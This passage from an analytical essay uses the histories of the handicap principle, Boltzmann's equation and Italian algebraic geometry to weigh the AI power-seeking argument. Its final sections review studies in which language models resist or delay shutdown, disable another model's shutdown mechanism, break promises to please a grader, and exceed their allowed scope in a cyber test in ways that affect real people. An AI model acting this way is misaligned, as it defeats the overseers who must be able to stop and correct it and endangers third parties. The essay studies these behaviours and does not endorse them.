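Someone who dismissed Zahavi in 1978 because three models had failed would have missed a good explanation of honest signals. All three models tested the version in which genes fix the display, so their failures were far from independent, and Zahavi had already identified that assumption in print. The delay had little to do with missing mathematics. In 1973, two years before Zahavi's first paper, the economist Michael Spence published a model in which employers can use education to identify able workers, even if it teaches nothing useful, because studying is harder for less able people. Penn and Számadó consider Spence's model nearly identical to Grafen's model, but no paper in a biology journal cited Spence's before Grafen's did.

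The early failures were therefore poor evidence that Zahavi had found nothing, and Grafen's success was equally poor evidence that the original idea had been clear. His theorem supported the claim that cheating must not benefit the cheater, but biologists took it to support the claim about waste as well. Thorstad's charge of premise shifting against the AI theorems is about the same kind of mistake. Biologists could have caught it in 1990 by asking whether a display would still be honest if it were no handicap to strong males.

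## Physics and mathematics: Boltzmann's equation and Italian algebraic geometry

Physicists waited about 150 years for a proof, valid over useful lengths of time, that Ludwig Boltzmann's equation for gases follows from the motion of particles. By comparison, economists waited 46 years for a model of the big push, and biologists waited 15 for Grafen's proof. Physicists used Boltzmann's equation in the meantime because its predictions matched their measurements. A group of Italian geometers in the late 19th and early 20th centuries also went well beyond what they could prove, but they couldn't check their claims by experiment. Later mathematicians confirmed much of their work and refuted some of it.

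### Counting collisions

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, far too many to follow one by one. In 1872 Boltzmann proposed following a distribution instead. Let f(v) be the density of particles near a given place and time whose velocity is close to v. Collisions knock some particles out of this group and bring others in, so Boltzmann's equation has the form

∂f/∂t + v · ∇f = total over possible collisions of [ f(v′) f(v₁′) − f(v) f(v₁) ]

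The left side is the change in f after allowing for particles that drift from place to place. The first product on the right counts collisions that give a particle velocity v, and the second counts collisions that deflect a particle that had velocity v. The full equation also weights each collision by how often it occurs.

Multiplying the two densities is valid only if the velocities of particles about to collide are independent, an assumption called molecular chaos. For example, if 10% of the particles near some point have velocity v and 20% have velocity v₁, then the first particle in a pair must have velocity v and the second v₁ 2% of the time. The assumption is plausible in a thin gas, where two particles about to meet have probably never met before. But collisions create correlations, because each particle's new velocity depends on the other's old one. If the two meet again, directly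 or through a chain of other particles, their velocities are no longer independent. Boltzmann did not prove that such meetings are rare enough to ignore.

### The reversed gas

Boltzmann showed that, under his equation, a quantity called entropy never decreases. For example, a gas released in one corner of a box spreads out and does not gather in the corner again. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If the velocity of every particle in the spread-out gas were reversed, the particles would retrace their paths to the corner. Newton's laws allow this, but Boltzmann's equation does not. An equation with a direction in time therefore cannot follow from Newton's laws alone.

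Loschmidt was right about that, and the extra ingredient is molecular chaos. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *On the dynamics of dilute gases*, explain that independence has to hold only for particles that are about to collide. In an ordinary gas, most correlated pairs have just collided and are moving apart, so they hardly affect the next collisions. Reversing every velocity sends these pairs back towards each other with their correlations intact, so the assumption fails.

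The reversed gas is possible but extremely unusual. In *How a Fried-Chicken Question Helped a Mathematician Cut Through Time*, Mihai points out that even a slight change to the reversed velocities would stop the particles from retracing their paths exactly. The claim therefore holds for nearly all starting arrangements of a gas, not every one. Boltzmann's argument had a hidden hypothesis, which mathematicians could later state exactly and investigate. But a critic in 1876 could reasonably have suspected that the argument was confused, since it seemed to get irreversible behaviour out of reversible laws.

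### Lanford's theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert included the passage from atoms to the laws of fluids in his list of problems for the new century. According to Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, nobody could pose Boltzmann's part of the problem as a clear mathematical question until Harold Grad worked out how the number of particles should grow as they shrink. Grad's scaling, which he described in 1958, treats the particles as N hard spheres of diameter ε and keeps Nε² constant as N goes to infinity. A moving sphere sweeps out a tube whose cross-section is proportional to ε², so the average distance between collisions stays the same. Halving the diameter requires four times as many spheres, but each has an eighth of the volume, so together they fill half as much space, and the fraction of space they fill approaches zero in the limit.

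Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation holds in this limit. If the spheres start independent, apart from not overlapping, the share of them in any range of positions and velocities will almost certainly be close to what the equation predicts. The proof works only for a fraction of the average time between one particle's collisions. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives that average as about a billionth of a second for air at room temperature and normal pressure.

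A great many collisions happen across the gas even in so short a time, which let Lanford show that reversible mechanics is consistent with Boltzmann's irreversible equation. But physicists use the equation to study how a gas settles into equilibrium or flows like a fluid, and those processes take longer than the time his proof covers.

The time limit came from Lanford's method, which adds up contributions from every possible history of collisions and does not exploit the way that gains and losses cancel. Bodineau and colleagues compare this, with some exaggeration, to solving the equation df/dt = f². If f starts at 1, the solution is

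1/(1 − t) = 1 + t + t² + t³ + …

which becomes infinite at t = 1. The sum breaks down then even if nothing unusual happens in the gas.

Mathematicians spent the next five decades trying to get past this limit. Kenig recounts that they succeeded only in special cases, such as small solutions or simplified versions of the problem. They knew the obstacle was the growing number of repeated collisions, which could make particles dependent on one another.

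### Cutting time into steps

Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed the limit in 2024. They proved that the equation remains accurate for as long as it has a suitably smooth solution, provided the spheres are small enough. That result was for a gas in open space, where the particles eventually spread out and stop colliding. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) extended it to a box with periodic boundaries, in which a particle that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one and collisions never stop, and connected it to earlier work on the equations of fluids. Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026, partly for this work.

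Deng, Hani and Ma's proof, as Bodineau and colleagues describe it in the 2026 survey, divides a long period into steps short enough for the sums over collision histories to converge. The particles are slightly correlated by the end of the first step, so the next step cannot assume they are independent. At every step, Deng, Hani and Ma therefore separate the independent part of the description from the correlations. They compare the independent part with the smooth solution of Boltzmann's equation and trace only the correlations back through the earlier steps. They represent each possible history as a graph, with a loop wherever particles that already share a history meet again. There are enormously many graphs, but a loop requires a tiny sphere to hit a particular tiny target, which makes the history much less likely. An algorithm cuts each graph into small pieces to show that enough of its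 loops have this effect. Each additional loop multiplies the number of graphs by at most a power of log(1/ε) but reduces their probability by a power of ε. As ε shrinks, the reduction in probability outweighs the growth in the number of graphs, so the correlations disappear in the limit.

The theorem still describes an idealized gas. Hard spheres do not rotate, vibrate or react chemically, and they affect each other only on contact. Bodineau and colleagues say the problem is fully open for more realistic forces that act at any distance. Mathematicians know of long-lasting smooth solutions only in certain settings, such as gases close to equilibrium. The step to fluid equations requires further smoothness, which rules out shock waves.

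*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the resulting fluid is only a rescaled thin gas, and that Hilbert's problem remains open for dense systems. The objection fairly describes the theorem's scope, since water is nothing like an infinitely thin gas, but it does not undermine the theorem. Bodineau and colleagues likewise say that a direct derivation for real fluids is far from understood.

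### Why physicists did not wait

In the 1910s Sydney Chapman and David Enskog independently used Boltzmann's equation to calculate how viscous a gas is and how well it conducts heat. They also predicted that a temperature difference would partly separate a mixture of two gases, and Chapman and F. W. Dootson confirmed this by experiment in 1917. Lanford's theorem came nearly 60 years later, and engineers did not then limit their use of the equation to the billionth of a second that the theorem covers. In 2022, before anyone had a proof for longer times, Bodineau and colleagues mentioned that people use the equation in calculations such as those for spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

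Measurements of this kind support an equation whether or not its derivation is sound, since a faulty argument can lead to a correct equation. The support is strongest for gases and conditions like those already tested. The proofs added an explanation of why particles about to collide are nearly independent, which the measurements could not provide.

Physicists who were already confident in Boltzmann's equation because of measurements had little reason to change their minds when a proof failed. A failed proof gives a mathematician more reason to reconsider if a persuasive argument is all they have.

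### Models in a display case

Algebraic geometers study shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1. By the late 19th century they had an elegant theory of curves, but surfaces seemed chaotic. Over the next few decades, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques sorted surfaces into families. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, call this classification a historic breakthrough, though its methods fell far short of modern standards of proof. Mathematicians later re-proved it with modern methods.

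In 1928 Castelnuovo described how they had worked. They constructed a large number of surfaces in their minds and sorted them into two imaginary display cases, one for surfaces that behaved much like curves and the other for surfaces that produced exceptions of all kinds. From these examples they guessed properties that all surfaces should have, then built new examples to test the guesses. They looked for a proof only after a guess had survived. Castelnuovo compared the procedure to experimental science.

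The comparison partly holds, because one surface that lacks a property refutes the claim that all surfaces have it. But the geometers could test a guess only on surfaces they knew how to construct, and they had to work out the properties of those surfaces by reasoning too. A measurement of a gas does not depend on the theory of collisions in this way.

Enriques often felt no need for the last step. He and his student Fabio Conforto had tried in vain to prove a certain statement. When Conforto said on a walk that he could not see why it was true, Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and replied that Conforto might as well say he could not see the dog. They found a way to include the statement in a book, but Conforto wrote in 1947 that it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof. Enriques may well have been right, but his intuition gave others no way to check the statement.

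### A theorem that held

One of the school's central claims concerns how curves can move on a surface. Two curves are called linearly equivalent if some ratio of polynomials is zero exactly along one of them and infinite exactly along the other. (With more general curves, one also has to count repetitions.) Moving a curve may produce curves that are not equivalent to it, and the Picard variety is the space that keeps track of these inequivalent possibilities. The claim is that its dimension equals a number called the irregularity of the surface:

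dimension of the Picard variety = q = p_g − p_a

Here p_g, the geometric genus, is the number of independent 2-forms (objects that can be integrated over an area) that are finite everywhere on the surface. The arithmetic genus, p_a, comes from a related count that is easier to calculate. For example, a product surface can be made by attaching a line to each point of a curve of genus 1, whose complex points form the surface of a doughnut. This product surface has p_g = 0 and p_a = −1, so q = 1. Its lines form a one-dimensional family, and no two of them are equivalent.

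Enriques published a proof in 1904. In his later account, translated in Mumford (2011), *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, everyone accepted the proof at first, but critics then found a gap. Enriques had shown that a curve could begin to move in the required directions, but not that it could keep going. The difference matters even in simple cases, such as the parabola y = x², which touches the line y = 0 at one point. Moving 0.01 along the line from that point takes you only 0.0001 away from the parabola, so to a first approximation you are still on both, but they have no other point in common.

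The theorem was true, though, and Henri Poincaré proved it in 1910 using analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus. The Italians still wanted a geometric proof, and in 1936 Enriques offered one that relied on curves "infinitely close" to a given curve. He called it fully rigorous. Castelnuovo, who edited Enriques's last book after Enriques died, warned readers that the argument had many gaps.

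Mumford judges that Enriques had the right ideas about these infinitely close curves but no idea how to define them precisely. Alexander Grothendieck later supplied the tools to do so, and with them the argument needs relatively few additions. In this case, making a vague concept precise did require better mathematics. The geometers also had a good reason to keep trying, because Poincaré's proof had already established the conclusion by a different method.

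### A claim that failed

Francesco Severi, the third leading member of the school, studied finite collections of points on a surface. These are called zero-cycles when points can also count negatively. Two collections of the same size are rationally equivalent if they belong to a family of collections that depends on a single number t through ratios of polynomials, possibly after adding the same extra points to both. In the plane, any two points are equivalent because a line joins them.

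Severi assumed that on every surface the classes of equivalent zero-cycles form a finite-dimensional space. This means that each surface has a number n such that any zero-cycle whose multiplicities add up to 0 is equivalent to one collection of n points minus another. Mumford (1969), in *Rational equivalence of 0-cycles on surfaces*, proved this false for every smooth complex surface, complete with its points at infinity, with geometric genus greater than 0. One such surface is x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = 1.

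Mumford's proof uses the 2-forms that such a surface has. Choosing n points on a surface takes 2n coordinates. Adding up a 2-form over the n points gives a 2-form on the space of all such collections, which must vanish on any family whose members are all equivalent. But near a typical collection, it can vanish only on families of at most n dimensions. Suppose Severi was right and only 100 dimensions remain once equivalent collections are treated as the same. Collections of 101 points have 202 coordinates, so there would be families of equivalent collections with at least 202 − 100 = 102 dimensions. The maximum is 101, so the assumption fails, and the same reasoning works for any other finite number.

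Severi had invented this way of using 2-forms himself. Mumford remarked that here "the technique of the Italians was superior to their vaunted intuition". Severi also made mistakes that are easier to state. In 1946, according to *Italian school of algebraic geometry*, he published a supposed proof that a surface of degree 6 in three-dimensional space can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. The Barth sextic, a degree 6 surface discovered later, has 65 nodes.

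### Whether the gaps gave warning

Enriques's theorem and Severi's assumption both lacked a proof when the two men first relied on them, so the lack of a proof did not distinguish the true claim from the false one. The gap in Enriques's argument was easier to see, because critics could identify the step that failed. Severi treated finite-dimensionality as almost evident and used it without always saying so, and Mumford often found it hard to discover which of Severi's results depended on it.

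Castelnuovo was more careful. In 1889 he used an unproved counting principle, roughly that the number of solutions stays the same when a curve breaks up into simpler pieces. He told readers that he was relying more on intuition than on mathematical reasoning, and argued that science benefits when people state what they assume and what they prove. Felix Klein gave a topological proof in 1892, and Severi proved an algebraic version in 1921. Readers could not have learned from Castelnuovo's warning that the principle was true, but they would have known which results to re-examine if it had turned out to be false.

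Experienced readers sometimes had other clues. *False theorems in print?*, a 1994 message to a mailing list, says that errors often occur where the writing is turgid. Its author and the geometer Joe Harris knew the subject well enough to realize immediately that a paper by Morin about a class of four-dimensional shapes must be wrong, though it took one of Harris's students to find the error. Outsiders had fewer clues. Another message to the list, *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, says that after Severi's later books, the rest of the world "was uncertain what had been proven and what not". Oscar Zariski and André Weil spent much of the 1940s and 1950s rebuilding the foundations.

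Stricter standards from the start would also have had a drawback. Brigaglia's chapter *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools* opens with the argument that, when mathematicians are exploring vast new territory, nothing could do more harm than insisting on strict rigour at every step. The classification of surfaces supports this, since Castelnuovo and Enriques might never have reached it if they had stopped to prove everything. But this does not mean that others should have relied on each claim before someone proved it.

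A physicist in 1950 who doubted Boltzmann's equation could compare its predictions with a real gas. A geometer who doubted one of Severi's claims could look for a counterexample or a proof, but either might take decades to find. The power-seeking argument is closer to Severi's case because its conclusion is about systems that nobody has built, although the behaviour of existing AI systems bears on some of its premises. Defenders who cite Boltzmann's equation as a precedent for a proof arriving late therefore also need evidence comparable to the gas measurements that supported it.

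## Tests that separate a confused concept from a late theorem

Well-known cases are a poor sample for estimating how often informal arguments like the power-seeking argument turn out to be right, because historians tend to choose stories that have an ending. The big push, the handicap principle, Boltzmann's equation and Enriques's theorem all went years without an adequate model or proof, and there was something true in each of them. Hardly anyone writes the history of an argument that nobody proved, refuted or used, and that its supporters gradually stopped mentioning.

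This can badly distort the record. Suppose 100 informal arguments resist formalization for 40 years, and 20 of them are sound. If historians write about 18 of the sound ones and only 4 of the others, 82% of the arguments they cover will be sound, even though only 20% of all the arguments are. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can't take the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule from the record.

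The record is more useful as a source of questions to ask about an argument while its theorem is still missing:

1. Can the argument's defenders name the tool they lack?
2. Do successive theorems come closer to real systems without proving less?
3. Do people who define the main concept independently end up with the same thing?
4. Does the informal argument itself need the hypothesis that fails?
5. Is there evidence for the conclusion that does not depend on the theorem?

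People who know how something turned out tend to notice the clues that pointed to that outcome, so good answers should raise confidence in an argument only moderately.

### Naming the missing tool

Anyone can blame a failure to formalize an argument on missing mathematics, so that explanation deserves weight only if others can check it. For example, the obstacle to proving Boltzmann's equation was specific enough that others could recognize the solution when it came in 2024.

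Defenders of the power-seeking argument lack an account of which goals training tends to produce. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses the example of stealing a pet snake to show what such an account has to explain. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because they have learned about theft in general. If all goals that fit the training data were equally likely, as Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes, learning not to steal garden snakes would not make a system any less likely to steal an albino one. Thorstad points out that current models generalize much better than this.

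The missing tool is a theory of generalization, and critics can see the gap as clearly as defenders can. Nobody has yet stated the problem as exactly as Grad did for gases, but a solution could be recognized by a practical test. It should predict, before anyone tests a newly trained model, how often that model will resist shutdown.

The coherence argument does worse, because the mathematics behind it is already complete and its defenders cannot name a missing tool. Someone may prove that certain kinds of training remove gaps in a system's preferences, but that result would apply only to those kinds of training, and the original argument was supposed to cover every capable agent.

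### Better theorems or smaller claims

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied what people do when a counterexample threatens an idea they like. His *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in the 1960s, follows an imaginary class discussing Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2

For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a picture frame made from four mitred pieces, it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One student in Lakatos's dialogue defends the claim that the result is always 2 by declaring that the frame is not a proper solid, which makes the claim cover fewer shapes. Lakatos called this "monster-barring".

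A better response is to find out which step of the proof fails. The usual proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for a frame because of the hole through its middle. Mathematicians eventually replaced the 2 in Euler's formula with 2 − 2h, where h is the number of such holes. The new formula is correct for both the cube and the frame, so the counterexample led to a more general theorem.

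Lakatos later drew a similar distinction in science. When a prediction fails, researchers who share a theory usually protect its central claims and revise the assumptions around them. He called a research programme progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures away. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it did.

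The power-seeking theorems have a fair record by the mathematical standard. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and still got a stronger ratio than before. The conclusion kept its scope but has not broadened much, since it still concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

A theorem that Thornley published in 2024 does not involve counting goals. As Thorstad explains it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or try to press it. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if no one presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to press it. For example, suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of shutdown is 50% and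 its expected value is 7. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10% and the expected value rises to 9.4.

This is more realistic than giving every goal equal weight, but the added realism comes partly from proving less. The theorem shows what follows from an agent's preference about staying switched on. It does not establish which preference a real system will have.

The informal argument comes closer to having made a successful prediction. Omohundro wrote in 2007 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves, when no AI system could have understood a warning that someone was about to switch it off. By 2025 researchers had found language models that interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. The argument did not predict how easily a clearer instruction would stop them. Defenders can plausibly reply that these models prioritize following instructions over finishing the task, but they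 added this explanation after seeing the results. Lakatos would have asked what new prediction this explanation leads to.

Economists have also improved the mathematics behind the coherence argument, but in this case the conclusion became weaker. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what remains of expected utility theory without the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options. Such an agent acts as if it had a set of utility functions, and it prefers one lottery to another only when all of them agree. The graduate who cannot rank surgery against the violin fits this description. One of her utility functions ranks both surgeon's jobs above the violinist's and another ranks both below, but each ranks the better-paid surgeon's job above the worse-paid one. The newer theorem describes real people better, but it gives less support to the claim that a capable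 agent will pursue a single objective.

### Independent definitions

Before the 1930s mathematicians could recognize a mechanical procedure, such as long division, but they had no exact definition of what such procedures can compute. Several people then found one by different routes. Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations from which one can derive a function's values. Alan Turing analysed what a clerk does with pencil and paper, and described an imaginary machine that works the same way, one symbol at a time. By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three methods define the same functions.

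If the informal idea of computability had mixed several things together, people who started from different places would probably have captured different parts of it. The agreement between their definitions is therefore strong evidence that mathematicians had one clear concept before anyone defined it. It is not conclusive, because definitions can also agree by leaving out the same thing. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal until Turing explained why a machine could carry out any procedure that a clerk could.

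Definitions of power agree only in easy cases. If one position offers every option that another does and some more besides, both Turner and colleagues and Tarsney rank it at least as high. They diverge when each position offers something that the other lacks. In Tarsney's example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent eliminate an outcome and the other lets it raise an outcome's chance to 1/2, and his definitions leave the two unranked. Turner and colleagues' measure, which for a patient agent is roughly the average value of its best option, always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how one draws the rewards:

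| Chance that each outcome is worth 1 (otherwise 0) | Average value if the agent can eliminate one outcome | Average value if it can raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The definitions are not fully independent either, since Tarsney describes close parallels between his and those of Turner and colleagues. The mathematical definitions are also about breadth of choice, while the argument's worrying conclusion is about control over people. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three things "disempowerment" could mean in the argument, and thinks much of what the word covers could fall well short of catastrophe. Thorstad observes that Turner and colleagues' definition of power matches none of the three. On this evidence, "power" is a much less unified concept than computability was.

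"Expected utility" does better, because Frank Ramsey in 1926, von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s and Leonard Savage in 1954 started from different assumptions about choice and all arrived at the rule of multiplying utilities by probabilities. But they all assumed that the agent can compare any two options, which critics of the coherence argument doubt. The mathematical concept is clear, and the confusion arises when people apply it to AI, as Shah's twitching robot showed.

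### Hypotheses the argument can do without

Bernoulli's proof assumed equal chances, but an insurer can rely on his insight even when the chances are unequal. One can test another argument the same way by asking whether it would still persuade someone who knew the theorem's hypothesis was false.

The power-seeking argument clearly still holds without some of its hypotheses. A robot that plays mediocre chess has as much reason to stay switched on as one that plays perfectly. It also does not matter much whether the robot can see every feature of its surroundings.

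The equal weighting of goals is a harder case. Tarsney uses random goals only to represent how little we know about an agent, and adds two premises to reach a catastrophic risk. The first is that if agents tend to seek power by default, developers will struggle to be very confident before deployment that they have trained this tendency out. The second is that a superhuman agent that wants power would be extremely dangerous. On this reading, the argument requires only enough doubt about what training achieves. Tarsney does not claim to know how much doubt there will be, and says it is unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard.

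Thorstad's point about the bank he would not rob also applies to shutdown. An assistant might value finishing a report at 5 and respecting its operator's wish that it stop at 20. It will then shut down, even though staying on would help it finish the report. The informal argument therefore depends on the assumption that concern for people carries too little weight to prevent a catastrophe. This assumption is hard to see in the theorems, because few of the goals counted in them would include any such concern.

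Thornley's theorem has a similar hypothesis, that the agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer staying on until someone asks it to stop. A request also carries information, since the person making it may have noticed a danger that the agent missed. Thornley argues that developers would find it difficult to train a reliable aversion to tampering. If he is right, the hypothesis could hold of real systems, but only because of a fact about training that the theorem does not establish.

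The coherence argument fails if a capable agent's preferences are incomplete, because such an agent need not act like a maximizer of one utility function.

### Shutdown during a maths test

Evidence that did not depend on a theorem supported Boltzmann's equation for decades. The nearest equivalent for the power-seeking argument comes from experiments on language models. These can support the argument by showing behaviour that resembles its conclusion, such as a model resisting shutdown. They can also support it by showing the mechanism, in which the model resists because shutdown would stop it from reaching a goal.

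Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, reported the best-known experiments in 2025. Thorstad describes the later paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked 13 models to solve maths problems and partway through told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

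Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action triggered the shutdown.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
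| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the task | 100% |

The two sets of clear instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. The researchers read Gemini's reasoning and found that it was trying to complete what it treated as its main task and could not determine which instruction took precedence. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply with the original version, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well in the same test. The researchers concluded that such behaviour is too sensitive to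 wording to be good evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

A commenter on the post replied that the power-seeking argument never depended on such a drive. Omohundro's chess robot stays on only to play chess, and Gemini reasoned the same way about its maths problems. One of the researchers answered that the results fit a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model with a particular task notices that shutdown would interrupt it, but showed no sign of a general tendency, acquired in training, to stay on whatever the task. The commenter thought the argument did not need a general tendency, because a more capable system would apply the same reasoning to more tasks and larger obstacles.

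The experiments support the commenter's view of the mechanism. Resistance appeared when work was unfinished and disappeared when it was done, as one would expect if staying on was only a means to finishing the work. The experiments also support the researcher's view of its strength, since one clear instruction overrode it, even when the model learned that it would be wiped. Thorstad adds that models could not do serious harm in Palisade's test. This limits what we can infer from the test about Carlsmith's conclusion, which requires the same kind of reasoning to prevail over strong reasons to stop.

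### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

A newer study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks more like the work people give to AI agents. The researchers took recordings of agents writing and repairing software, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator.

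Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions recorded by real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting.

The low rates depend partly on the signature check. In earlier runs without it, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of requests on the command-line tasks, compared with none when it could check. Some caution is sensible when a model can't check, because a request may come from an attacker. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorized requests in files that the models had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32, and Fable 5 stopped for one.

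Doubt about who sent the request cannot explain every failure, because 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. About a quarter of the failures in those sessions included a statement that the task came first. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, responded to one warning about its budget by writing that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out". Requests saying that the task had been cancelled had the lowest failure rate in all three settings. That fits the mechanism, because a model has no reason to finish a cancelled task. But the models gave no reason for half of the failures on the bug-fixing tasks, and a model may carry on out of habit.

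The study has two gaps that matter for the power-seeking argument. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to prevent its operator from asking it to stop. They also tested only goals that people gave the models in the task, whereas the argument is mainly about unintended goals that systems acquire in training.

Resisting shutdown is also only one part of power-seeking. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, 2026) gave seven models the job of running a simulated computer system and looked for self-preservation, unnecessary resource-gathering, concealment and attempts to gain autonomy. Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of such behaviour ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected every case when Azarm explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to the test missing such behaviour. The results suggest that current models rarely seek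 power in routine work, where extra power may not help much.

Some behaviour resembles an argument's conclusion without fitting its mechanism. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of friendly interactions with. The prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task, and another model's survival need not help a model with its own work, so instrumental convergence is not an obvious explanation. The models may, for example, have been imitating loyalty between people, which is common in their training text.

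Contrived scenarios have a similar weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and finds weak evidence for it in both. In one of them, a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve. The review concludes that such studies cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario.

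### What training strengthens

Experiments on partly trained models are more directly relevant to the missing theory of training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader behaves like one that aims to do what the developers intend.

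Højmark and colleagues took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In each pair, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the work.

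| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader thus made a much larger difference late in training. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless preferences, such as which quotation mark to type. When the invented documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, the models' preference between the two sides changed little during training. This control indicates that the models were not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

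Højmark and colleagues suggest that training favours attention to the grader because it is useful in many environments. That matches what van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts, but it need not be instrumental convergence. A model may have come to value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect some other goal, and only in the second case is approval a means. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish the two.

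*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) found that training can also weaken the relevant behaviour. The researchers tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 scenarios on topics such as shutdown, deception and making copies of itself, and another AI model judged whether the answers showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The share of answers that did was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end.

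If reinforcement learning always strengthened such reasoning, the share should have kept rising, so this result is weak evidence against that simple prediction. Alparslan and colleagues measured what the model wrote, not what it did, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average. The training also rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer can check, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a model may have little use for resources or continued operation. The study did not examine training on long tasks, which the commenter on Google DeepMind's post expected to strengthen the reasoning.

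### Real incidents and limited capability

Some evidence now comes from outside simulations. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

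Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident, and three others the company had reported, partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is close to the mechanism in the power-seeking argument, since the harm was a by-product of pursuing an assigned goal. But taking unauthorized steps to complete an exercise is far from seeking lasting control, and a tendency to cut corners would explain those steps without any plan to gain power.

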